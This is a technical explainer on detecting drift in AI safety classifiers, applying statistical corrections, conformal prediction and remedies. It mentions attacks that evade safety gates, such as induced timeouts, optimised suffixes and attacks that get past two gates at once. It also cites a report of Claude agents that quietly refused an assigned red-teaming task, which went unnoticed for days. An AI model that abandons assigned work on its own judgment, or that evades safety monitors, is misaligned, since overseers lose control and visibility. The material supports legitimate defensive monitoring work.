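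But the failures may not be random. If attackers learn to cause timeouts or empty replies, they could use the whole budget to get 30,000 attacks through, five times the usual number of misses. The operator can detect this by scoring every skipped conversation later, which adds about 0.1% to the gate's work. If the harmful share of these conversations is well above 0.2%, someone may be causing the failures on purpose, and the operator should investigate even if most of the budget remains.

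Rare catastrophic events are a harder problem because there are too few of them to measure recall reliably. Suppose that one conversation in ten million is a serious attempt to build a biological weapon, or three a month in the worked example. At 90% recall, the gate would miss one about every three months, and 74% of months would have no misses. If recall fell to 50%, 22% of months would still have none. Reviewers label only about 0.3% of passed conversations, so they would be unlikely to find a miss when there was one, and a month with no recorded misses is almost no evidence that the gate works.

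For such categories, a single confirmed miss should open an incident, however much of the budget is left. Google accepts that investigating every failed request can make sense when each one matters a great deal, but notes that the alert comes too late to prevent the failure. The operator should therefore set objectives for things frequent enough to measure, such as coverage and drill results in the severe category. Gradual releases also give engineers more time to respond. With a 99.999% objective, a complete failure uses up the monthly budget in 26 seconds, or in 43 minutes if the change has only been released to 1% of traffic. Neither these objectives nor gradual releases will reveal an attack that is unlike anything in the drills.

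Targets can also encourage people to improve the number instead of the gate. A team judged only on false positives can raise the cutoff, and one judged on anchor-set recall can train on the anchor items. A team judged on coverage can easily improve it by excluding some traffic from the count. The contractor platform was outside both the gate and the February assessment, though there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic excluded it deliberately to improve coverage.

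Service-level objectives are harder to game when indicators are paired. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to block fewer harmless biology questions, and checking that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and on research that could be misused. An operator should likewise report false positives and recall together. The operator should also keep drill items away from the people who train the gate, and have someone outside the team approve any change to what counts as traffic.

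People also have to look at the underlying data. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an internal safety experiment in which Claude agents were supposed to invent new kinds of harmful training data that monitors would miss. One agent objected and wrote in a shared notebook that it would only refine existing methods, and others followed. The automated scores continued to look normal. Staff discovered the change three days later, when someone read the notebook because progress seemed slow.

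### Official requirements for monitoring after release

Official texts require monitoring but leave the numerical targets to the operator. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, calls for organisations to monitor how an AI system and its components behave in production, which would include a safety gate. It also calls for a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals, incident response, recovery and change management.

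The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to monitor them by collecting and analysing performance data throughout their lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of becoming aware of them, so the deadline does little to shorten a failure that nobody has noticed. An ordinary chatbot's gate isn't automatically a high-risk system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

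Reuters reported that six companies in the United States, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the standards require.

Companies' own commitments can be just as general. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says the company regularly updates its usage policy and its detection methods, including classifiers, based on how people use its models. An auditor could test a more specific promise, such as one that gives a coverage figure for every route and the date of the last drill on each.

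## Telling a change in risk from a change in measurement

The worked example could change in many ways, and these four are easy to confuse on a chart of daily flags.

| Version | What changes | Flags per day | Precision | Misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 6,790 | 26.5% | 200 |
| A | Prevalence doubles to 0.4% | 8,580 | 42.0% | 400 |
| B | The false-positive rate drifts to 0.68% | 8,586 | 21.0% | 200 |
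| C | Recall falls to 60% | 6,190 | 19.4% | 800 |
| D | Prevalence doubles and recall halves to 45% | 6,780 | 26.5% | 2,200 |

A and B differ by six flags a day, but people are attempting more harm only in A. C reduces the count by 600 flags, which is less than the ordinary daily variation of about 680 assumed earlier. D is the most dangerous, with eleven times the usual number of misses, but it changes the count by only ten flags.

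A drift alarm can't tell these apart, so the operator needs further checks, and it makes sense to do the cheap ones first.

### Checks that need no new labels

Coverage is the first thing to check. If 10% of conversations stop reaching the gate, flags fall to about 6,110 a day, which looks much like C. Comparing the assistant's log with the gate's records on every route rules this out.

It also helps to follow a few results to the end of the process. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model used as a judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But nobody had connected those notes to the gate, which failed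 a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

The next step is to check the change log, which should give the time of every change to the gate, the guarded model, the embedding model, the retrieved documents, the policy and the labelling instructions. A jump within minutes of a release suggests that the release caused it. Timing alone is weaker evidence when releases are frequent. If a company releases something on one day in three, an unrelated change in users' behaviour has a one-in-three chance of starting on a release day. The log also omits any update that a hosted gate's provider didn't announce.

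Rescoring the anchor set can reveal such an update, as rescoring old texts did for Perspective API. If an update caused B, the gate will now flag about 136 of the 20,000 harmless anchor items instead of 100. If every item gets its old score, the gate hasn't changed, and the cause must be in the traffic, the retrieved documents or the labels. Even then, all four versions are still possible. An influx of nursing students could produce B, and a new kind of attack could produce C or D, without changing any anchor scores.

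If the gate did change, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same live conversations. Suppose a new version went live just before flags rose from 6,790 to 8,586. If the old version flags 6,790 of that day's conversations, the whole rise came from the new version. If it also flags 8,586, the rise came from the traffic. If it flags 7,500, the traffic accounts for 710 of the extra flags and the new version for 1,086. This comparison covers new topics that the anchor set lacks, but it isn't possible if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

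### Labels above and below the cutoff

Labelling about 200 randomly chosen flagged conversations is enough to tell A from B. Reviewers would expect to find about 84 harmful conversations in A and 42 in B. If the operator uses 63 as the cutoff, chance will lead to the wrong conclusion only about once in 1,000 times. The batch should also include some conversations from the baseline period, to check that the reviewers' standards haven't changed.

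The labels also give a minimum for the number of harmful conversations. In A, 42% of 8,580 flags is about 3,600 harmful conversations. There were only 2,000 in total at launch, so even a gate with perfect recall would have caught no more than 2,000 if the number of attempts hadn't changed. With 200 labels, the margin of error on precision is about 7 points, but 35% of 8,580 is still about 3,000. The operator can therefore conclude that harmful attempts have increased without knowing the gate's current recall.

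B is harder to confirm. Its 1,800 true flags match the baseline, but the count would be the same if harm had doubled and recall had halved. In D, precision is the same as at launch, so labels on flagged items reveal no change.

C and D become visible only in a sample from below the cutoff. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 random passed conversations a day for three days, and the operator investigates if they find five or more misses:

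| | Expected misses in 9,000 labels | Chance of finding five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline or B | 1.8 | 4% |
| A | 3.6 | 30% |
| C | 7.2 | 85% |
| D | 19.9 | Almost 100% |

Sampling more heavily near the cutoff can speed this up, unless the new misses have very low scores.

Together, the two samples give estimates of prevalence and recall. In C, 1,200 true flags and 800 misses add up to the usual 2,000 harmful conversations, so recall has fallen to 60%. In D, 1,800 true flags and 2,200 misses add up to 4,000, so prevalence has doubled and recall has fallen to 45%. If recall on the anchor set has fallen too, the gate has become worse. If it hasn't, people are probably attempting harm in new ways.

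A change of policy, such as the new rule on electricity meters, can also look like a loss of recall. Reviewers can check for this by labelling each miss under both policies. If the old policy allowed most of the extra misses, the change of policy explains them.

An operator with access to the gate's internals can get an earlier hint from Sandoval and Topcu's monitor, whose separate counters for passed and blocked items also show the direction of a change. A rise in probable errors among passed items suggests C or D, and a rise among blocked items suggests B. The hint depends on how accurately the probes estimate those errors, so it can't replace the labels.

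### Groups and outside evidence

Splitting the numbers by user group, language and product can show where a change began. If 1,500 of the 1,796 extra flags in B come from a product for nursing schools, a general fault in the gate is unlikely. If they are spread evenly across all products, a new version is a better explanation than a new group of users. A new version can also affect just one language, so a concentrated change doesn't prove that the traffic caused it.

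*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of search into a statistical test. The test first looks for any subgroup whose performance has fallen by more than a set amount, separately for changes in the inputs and changes in the labels. If it finds one, it checks whether a few variables can explain the fall. The operator has to choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest fall worth investigating beforehand, which prevents alarms over trivial differences.

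This approach needs labels from both periods, and misses are usually too rare to split. At the baseline rate, a month of sampling yields about 18 misses, which is an average of fewer than two for each of ten languages. Splits are therefore much more useful for explaining a change in flags than a change in recall.

The last check is evidence from outside the gate, such as reports from users, investigations of accounts, and warnings from other companies or the police. If attempts have doubled, investigators may find more accounts from the same campaign, or other companies may see the campaign too. This evidence is useful only if it doesn't start from the gate's own flags. An investigation team that works through flagged accounts would find no extra cases in D, because the number of true flags hasn't changed.

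### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with medical tests, because the share of people who test positive isn't the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For a gate, flags come from harmful and harmless items:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

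Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives

flag rate = false-positive rate + prevalence × (recall − false-positive rate)

and therefore

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With a flag rate of 0.858%, recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, prevalence is

(0.00858 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.40%

With a false-positive rate of 0.68%, the same flag rate gives

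(0.00858 − 0.0068) / (0.9 − 0.0068) = 0.20%

An increase of 0.18 points in the false-positive rate can thus make harm appear to have doubled. The formula converts a flag rate into a prevalence only if the operator knows the gate's current error rates. With the error rates from launch, it gives 0.40% for both A and B, 0.13% for C and 0.20% for D, and only the estimate for A is right. In C, the operator would conclude that harm had fallen by a third when misses had quadrupled.

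Even in A, the estimate is imprecise. If the operator measured the error rates on 20,000 harmless and 400 harmful anchor items, the 95% margin of error on the 0.40% estimate is about 0.11 percentage points. About 95% of the variance comes from the harmless items, so adding harmful ones would barely narrow the margin.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a medical example of the same difficulty. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives a prevalence of 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only those 32 people.

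The correction can also produce an impossible result. If the flag rate fell to 0.45%, the formula would give a prevalence of about −0.06% using the launch error rates. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a value means the error rates are incompatible with the observed rate. An operator can treat it as a warning that the stored false-positive rate is out of date or badly measured, because a gate can't flag a smaller share of its traffic than its false-positive rate unless its recall is even lower.

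Researchers now use the same correction for language models that judge other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it can remain unbiased when the human-labelled sample comes from a different distribution, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. An operator could therefore reuse old labels, but only if the judge's error rates for correct and incorrect answers have stayed the same, and the operator doesn't know whether they have when a gate has just set off an alarm.

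*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which reusing one set of error rates to correct the results for two different models ranked the worse model first with high confidence. The bias grows as the denominator of the correction formula shrinks. In the worked example the denominator is 0.895, so it magnifies errors by only 12%. The danger there comes from how rare harm is, because even a small error in the false-positive rate is large compared with the prevalence.

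The formula fails if a gate flags nothing, as in the coffee-ordering case. Zhang, Wang and Lei note that no correction can recover the true defect rate from a flag rate of zero.

### Black-box shift estimation

Many gates sort harm into categories, and an operator may want to know which category has grown. Black-box shift estimation extends the Rogan-Gladen correction to any number of categories. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed it for machine learning in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) and later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in the 1960s. The method needs only a classifier's outputs, so it also works with a hosted gate.

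Suppose the gate in the worked example sorts harmful requests into hacking and fraud, and makes these decisions:

| True category | Passes | Flags as hacking | Flags as fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Hacking | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Fraud | 10% | 5% | 85% |

If h is the true share of hacking requests and f is the true share of fraud requests, then

hacking flags = 0.003 × (1 − h − f) + 0.80h + 0.05f

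fraud flags = 0.002 × (1 − h − f) + 0.10h + 0.85f

At launch, hacking and fraud each make up 0.1% of traffic, and the gate produces 3,844 hacking flags and 2,946 fraud flags a day. Later, the daily counts rise to 5,438 and 3,142. Solving the two equations for each category's share of traffic shows that hacking has tripled to 0.3%, while fraud is still at 0.1%. The extra fraud flags are hacking requests that the gate put in the wrong category.

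The equations have a unique solution only if the gate responds differently enough to each category. If it treated hacking and fraud alike, the operator could estimate their total but not the share of each.

The method also assumes pure label shift, which is reasonable if more people start sending the same jailbreaks as before. A new attack breaks this assumption because the hacking requests look different, and the gate may no longer flag 80% of them. If it flags fewer, the estimate will be too low.

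Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an unchanged distribution of outputs means an unchanged distribution of labels. In D, the flag rate barely moves while harm doubles, which shows how heavily the result depends on those assumptions. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of an epidemic in which a disease becomes more common while mutations or partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Similarly, an attack campaign can change both how many people attempt harm and what their attempts look like if someone has published a method that works.

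Lipton and colleagues suggest testing the assumption by reweighting the old labelled data to match the estimated category shares, then comparing it with the new unlabelled data using maximum mean discrepancy. If the two still differ by more than sampling error, something besides the shares has changed. Because maximum mean discrepancy is poor at detecting rare harm, this test could easily miss a new attack. It could also detect a difference after an influx of nursing students, even if harmful requests looked the same as before.

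### Attributing a change in performance

Once an operator has labels from two periods, other methods can divide a change in the error rate among its causes, usually changes in P(X) and P(Y | X).

Suppose medical questions grow from 2% to 5% of traffic in the same month that the operator adopts a stricter rule on drug doses. The new rule raises the gate's error rate on medical questions from 2% to 6%. On everything else, the rate stays at 0.5%. The overall error rates would be:

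| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of questions | 0.530% | 0.610% |
| New mix of questions | 0.575% | 0.775% |

The total increase is 0.245 points, but how it divides between the mix and the rule depends on which changes first. If the mix changes first, it adds 0.045 points and the rule adds 0.200. If the rule changes first, it adds 0.080 and the mix adds 0.165. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each one's contribution over all possible orders, which assigns 0.105 points to the mix and 0.140 to the rule.

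Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply this calculation to any number of causes. They reweight old data to estimate the combinations that never occurred, such as the old rule with the new mix. In one test, they trained a model to predict deaths among intensive-care patients in the American Midwest, after removing older patients from the data. The model was less accurate in the South, and because of the removal they knew that age was one cause. The method attributed 29.5% of the loss of accuracy to differences in age. Adding older patients to the training data shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%.

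The method requires the operator to know which variables influence which. Zhang, Singh and colleagues construct two cases with the same change in performance, one where X causes Y and one where Y causes X, and the correct attribution differs between them. Both directions are plausible for a gate, because a user's intention shapes the text and a reviewer derives the label from the text.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) train a classifier to distinguish old items from new ones and use it to find the kinds of item that occur in both periods. They then divide the change in loss by cause: more of the difficult items that were already common, different labels for similar items, and poor performance on items that were rare or absent before. For a gate, a large contribution from the third cause would suggest a new topic or a new attack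 that needs fresh labels. The method doesn't require knowing how individual variables influence one another.

None of these divisions separates a change in risk from a change in measurement, since either can change P(X) or P(Y | X). For example, Zhang, Singh and colleagues attributed most of a tumour detector's loss of accuracy at new hospitals to differences in the images. Those differences could come from the patients or from how each hospital prepares and scans its slides.

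Diagnosing a cause by elimination is also risky. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, first tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains a model's decline, then tests for covariate shift, and attributes the rest to decay of the model itself. In a safety gate, the rest would include the effects of labeller drift and any unlogged change.

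*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes estimating, without current labels, how much performance each possible repair would recover, which is closer to what an engineer needs to know. According to the paper, a test that allows for only one source of change can be inaccurate when there are two. For rare misses, any of these methods would need far more labelled harmful items than most operators have, so the two labelled samples should come first.

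### When the gate changes what people do

So far, the gate and the traffic have changed separately. In practice, people react to a gate, and their reactions change the numbers used to judge it.

Retries are the simplest case. Suppose the application starts inviting blocked users to rephrase, half of them try once more, and the gate flags 60% of the retries. The 1,800 harmful conversations the gate blocks lead to 900 retries, of which it misses 360. The 4,990 false flags lead to 2,495 retries.

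| | Before | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Flags | 6,790 | 8,827 |
| Precision | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 80.7% |
| Misses | 200 | 560 |

Flags rise by 30%, about as much as in A or B, but precision doesn't change. If each person had one harmful conversation at first, the same 2,000 people are responsible for all the harmful conversations now. Counting people as well as conversations would show this, at least for those who don't open new accounts. This is still a change in risk, because more harm gets through, but a product decision caused it rather than a new group of attackers.

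A new gate can also discourage people from making harmful attempts. If attempts fell by a third and recall stayed at 90%, the gate would flag about 6,193 conversations a day with a precision of 19.4%. Those figures are almost identical to those in C, where attempts stay the same and recall falls. The gate would miss 133 attempts a day if attempts fell, compared with 800 in C, so the sample below the cutoff again distinguishes the two cases.

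To measure how users react to a new version of the gate, the operator could randomly assign accounts to the old or new version for a few weeks. Running both versions on the same live items can't measure this, because users have already responded to the version that was active. Assigning individual conversations wouldn't work either, since a blocked user's next attempt might go to the other version. For the most serious kinds of harm, leaving some accounts with a weaker gate may be too dangerous.

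### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Hospitals faced a similar problem in spring 2020. Many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score reaches a cutoff. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many.

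Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts, using the same cutoff throughout:

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the increase in the share came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients, or from a change in how the model scored patients.

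Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct, so their data can't show whether this was closer to A or B. Other evidence suggests that the risk really had changed. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined records from five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022 and found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive test. In the first months, a third of those patients died.

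This makes it likely that many of the extra alerts identified seriously ill people, but it doesn't show how many. COVID-19 may also have raised the scores of patients without sepsis. It was also unclear which alerts were useful, because hospitals had designed many of their responses for bacterial sepsis. Doctors could have learned much more by reviewing 200 random alerts from before the pandemic, 200 from after it started, and a sample of patients who had no alert.

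### Which instrument catches which case

The table assumes that the operator knows the baseline figures and that the labelling standard hasn't changed.

| Instrument | A: prevalence doubles | B: false positives rise | C: recall falls | D: prevalence doubles, recall halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Rises 26% | Rises 26% | Falls 9%, within normal variation | No visible change |
| Change log, anchor set and version comparison | Show no cause in the gate | Catch it if the gate changed | Catch it if the gate changed | Catch the loss of recall if the gate changed |
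| Rogan-Gladen or black-box shift estimation with launch error rates | 0.40%, correct | 0.40%, but the truth is 0.20% | 0.13%, but the truth is 0.20% | 0.20%, but the truth is 0.40% |
| 200 labelled flags | Catch it: precision is 42% | Separate it from A: precision is 21% | Weak evidence: precision is 19% | Miss it: precision is unchanged |
| 9,000 labelled passes | Catch it 30% of the time | Show no rise in misses | Catch it 85% of the time | Catch it almost every time |
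| Splits by group | Show where flags rose | Show where flags rose | May show a fall in one group | May show changes that cancel in the total |
| Reports and investigations | May show more attempts | Show no rise in harm | May reveal some misses | May reveal more attempts and some misses |

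## Responding to a confirmed change

The remedy for a confirmed change depends on its cause. The review queue grows both when an update raises every score and when more people attempt harm, but the operator should raise the cutoff only in the first case.

| Confirmed cause | First remedy | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations bypass the gate | Restore coverage | Score the conversations it skipped |
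| A release changed the scores | Roll the release back | Choose a new cutoff before trying again |
| Scores moved but still rank items well | Move the cutoff | Check recall on harmful anchor items |
| Scores no longer match the frequency of harm | Recalibrate the scores | Convert the cutoff to the new scale |
| The gate misses a new kind of attack | Add a second gate | Retrain the first one |
| The policy changed | Relabel the anchor set | Retrain the gate or rewrite its prompt |
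| Reviewers became stricter or more lenient | Correct the estimates | Leave the gate alone |
| More people attempt the same kinds of harm | Leave the cutoff alone | Add reviewers and investigate accounts |

### Choosing a remedy

Rolling back is the fastest way to undo a bad release, but the operator has to roll back a guarded model together with its probe, and an embedding model together with its stored list. With a hosted gate, this is possible only if the provider still offers the earlier version.

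If the release has to stay, the operator can choose a new cutoff using stored harmless items. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 harmless prompts in nine tests covering seven updates, and in each test the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Recall didn't always recover. After the worst update, it was 35.1% at the new cutoff, compared with 39.6% before.

Recalibration helps when people or software read the scores as probabilities. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of loan data, uses isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from old scores to new ones. Like temperature scaling, isotonic regression keeps items in the same order. If harmful items now rank below harmless ones, neither recalibration nor a new cutoff can separate them, and the gate needs retraining.

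A second gate can help during retraining. Leong collected 49 attacks with machine-optimised suffixes that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of them, and GPT-4o mini flagged 84% of a set of 49 with a false-positive rate of 0.7%. A gate with that false-positive rate would add as many as 6,986 false flags a day if it ran on all the traffic in the worked example. Running it only on the 10,000 conversations that score between 0.50 and 0.80 would cost far less, but would miss new attacks with low scores. Some attacks can also get past both gates. In a test where the attacker had full access to two similar classifiers, 11 of 20 attacks ended with both scores below 0.5.

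### Holding the flag rate constant

When the queue grows, a team may be tempted to raise the cutoff until the number of flags returns to normal. Suppose prevalence doubles in the worked example, and the higher cutoff has 78% recall and a 0.37% false-positive rate.

| Per day, after prevalence doubles | Old cutoff | Higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 3,600 | 3,120 |
| False flags | 4,980 | 3,685 |
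| All flags | 8,580 | 6,805 |
| Precision | 42.0% | 45.8% |
| Misses | 400 | 880 |

The queue is back to its usual length and precision is higher than ever, but misses have more than quadrupled from the original 200. The higher cutoff removes 1,775 conversations a day from the review queue, and 480 of those are harmful.

When the prevalence of harmful conversations doubles and nothing else changes, the odds of harm roughly double at every score. A conversation that had a 10% chance of being harmful (odds of 1 to 9) now has an 18% chance (2 to 9). If misses and false flags do as much harm as before, more conversations are now worth flagging, so there is a case for lowering the cutoff rather than raising it. If reviewers can't keep up, the gate can keep blocking at the old cutoff while they read the most serious cases first and a random sample of the rest.

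Shire and Kim tested a similar shortcut after model updates. They found the old cutoff's rank among 1,000 unlabelled prompts, 1% of them harmful, and put the new cutoff at the same rank. This worked well as long as the harmful share stayed at 1%. Recall was only 20% to 32% when the share rose to 5%, and 4% to 7% when it rose to 25%. A cutoff chosen from harmless prompts alone avoids this problem, because a rise in harmful traffic doesn't affect those prompts.

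A constant number of alerts can also hide a change in who gets them. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines a hospital model that gained laboratory results as a new input. With alerts fixed at the top 20% of visits, the share of admitted patients without laboratory results who triggered an alert fell by 72% to 80% in every racial group. In a version that kept the original model and added a term for laboratory results, patients without results kept the same order relative to each other, but patients with results moved past them. Changing how the alert list was filled closed the gap, while changing the model only narrowed it. A gate that gains a new input, such as account history, could lose recall for new users in the same way.

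### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate, using only labelled examples. Leong uses a version that can also send uncertain cases to a reviewer:

1. Take n labelled items that the gate hasn't trained on. Give each a nonconformity score, which is one minus the probability the gate assigned to the item's true label.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the nonconformity scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the one in position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up.
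3. For a new item, calculate the nonconformity score for "harmful" and for "harmless", and keep each label whose score is at most q.
4. If exactly one label remains, act on it. If both or neither remain, send the item to a reviewer.

With 999 items and ε = 10%, q is the 900th-lowest nonconformity score. Suppose it is 0.35. A conversation that the gate scores at 0.31 has a nonconformity score of 0.31 for "harmless" and 0.69 for "harmful". Only "harmless" is below q, so the conversation passes. If the gate scores a conversation at 0.85, only "harmful" is below q. If it scores one at 0.50, neither label is, and the conversation goes to a reviewer.

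The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old items and the new one is equally likely. The new item's nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so coverage, the percentage of the time that the true label remains, is at least 90%.

Overall coverage is a poor target for a safety gate. If 0.2% of items are harmful, a gate that labels everything harmless has 99.8% coverage. The operator should instead calibrate on each class separately. A cutoff at the 100th-highest score among 20,000 harmless items already does almost exactly this. Berlin notes that a cutoff at the kth-highest of n harmless scores has an expected false-positive rate of k / (n + 1), here 100 / 20,001.

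### Reweighting old examples

If the mix of traffic has changed, the old items and the new one are no longer exchangeable. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving each old item a weight:

w(x) = P₁(x) / P₀(x)

This is how much more common items like x are now than when the operator collected the examples. The method then replaces the ordinary quantile with a weighted one, in which old item i counts for

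p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x))

The new item x gets the remaining share, and the calculation treats its nonconformity score as infinitely high, which keeps the result cautious.

Suppose medical questions grow from 2% to 5% of harmless traffic, and the anchor set has 400 medical items and 19,600 others. Each medical item gets a weight of 5 / 2 = 2.5, and each of the others gets 95 / 98 = 0.97. If the old cutoff flags 40 medical items and 60 others, the weighted count is

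40 × 2.5 + 60 × 0.97 ≈ 158

The false-positive rate on the new mix is about 0.79% instead of 0.5%. The operator can raise the cutoff until the weighted count is back to 100, without any new labels.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. After they changed the mix of test items, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from one trial to the next with weights, because a few heavily weighted items can dominate the result. A common formula for the effective sample size is

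(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the medical example this is about 19,100 of the 20,000 items, so weighting loses little precision. The loss would be much larger if a few items had very large weights. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls the weighted method the standard tool for this problem, but the method's basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an operator's own set can give lower coverage.

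The method also requires that the correct label for each item stays the same, so it can't handle the new rule on electricity meters. And it can only reweight stored data, so if the anchor set has no questions from nursing students, or no examples of a new kind of attack, reweighting can't make the set represent them.

A change in prevalence requires different weights, which depend on the label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers this case. When prevalence doubles, each harmful item gets a weight of 2 and each harmless item gets 0.998. If the operator calibrates on harmless items alone, the weights are all equal, so the cutoff does not change.

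### Leong's reweighting failure

In practice the operator has to estimate the weights. The usual method is to train a classifier to distinguish old items from new ones. If the classifier gives an item a probability p of being new, the item's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p).

Leong tested reweighting on the same four safety classifiers as the drift alarms, with 300 calibration items and three kinds of shift. It failed completely for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Their embeddings have 768 to 4,096 coordinates, enough for the second classifier to separate old items from new ones perfectly. It gave every old item almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the minimum Leong allowed, 0.1, which had the same effect as not reweighting at all. The software raised no error, and the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

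For DeBERTa, reweighting raised coverage on paraphrased harmful prompts from 39.5% to 78.5%, still well below the 90% target. On prompts with machine-optimised suffixes, it raised coverage by only 2 percentage points.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On jailbreaks from public collections, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The 69.0% for ShieldGemma is its coverage without any weights. Coverage had already reached 76.5% with the failed weighting, mostly or entirely because of how Leong's formula treats the new item, so reducing the dimensions added about 13 points. With 64 dimensions, reweighting failed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it failed for both models. Leong didn't measure coverage after the reduction on the other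 two kinds of shift.

Even the improved figures are weak evidence that the method would help a live gate. All the calibration items were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the texts, and the method doesn't allow for that. Leong also didn't measure how many items would go to reviewers. This matters because keeping both labels for every item would give 100% coverage but send all the traffic to reviewers.

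An operator can catch this failure by testing the second classifier on items it wasn't trained on. In a control experiment, Leong randomly split embeddings of ordinary traffic into two groups. The classifier told them apart with 94% accuracy on its training items, but its ROC-AUC on other items was 0.53, close to guessing. The apparent difference came from having too many dimensions and too few items.

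With fresh labels, operators don't need to estimate weights. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper on predicting power grid overloads, found that a fixed threshold and one that adjusted to recent outcomes both failed as demand changed. It recommends checking a sample of current cases, because the weights are unknown when the operator needs them.

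Separate cutoffs can also make some recalibration unnecessary. If medical questions and all others each have a cutoff with a 0.5% false-positive rate, the overall rate stays at 0.5% whatever the mix. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate cutoff for each role when screening AI agents' actions. These cutoffs stayed within the permitted error rate through nine stages of simulated drift. For a single fixed cutoff, the paper suggests measuring how much the mix of roles has changed, and recalibrating when the change is almost large enough to push errors over the limit.

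### Repairing a gate with a few hundred labels

Sandoval and Topcu use new labels to repair a gate without retraining it. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), uses the same probes that monitor probable errors. If a probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the software reverses it.

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 current items and uses them to refit the probes, then tests the result on another 300. The update passes if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its pre-drift level and the false-positive rate is no more than 5 points above its own. If the update fails, the operator can add 300 more labels and try again, for up to four attempts in total. If all four fail, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself.

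In 100 simulated drift episodes with Llama Guard 3, this procedure repaired 79 within the label budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600 and the maximum was 1,500. When Sandoval and Topcu allowed as many labels as the dataset could supply, 87 episodes passed.

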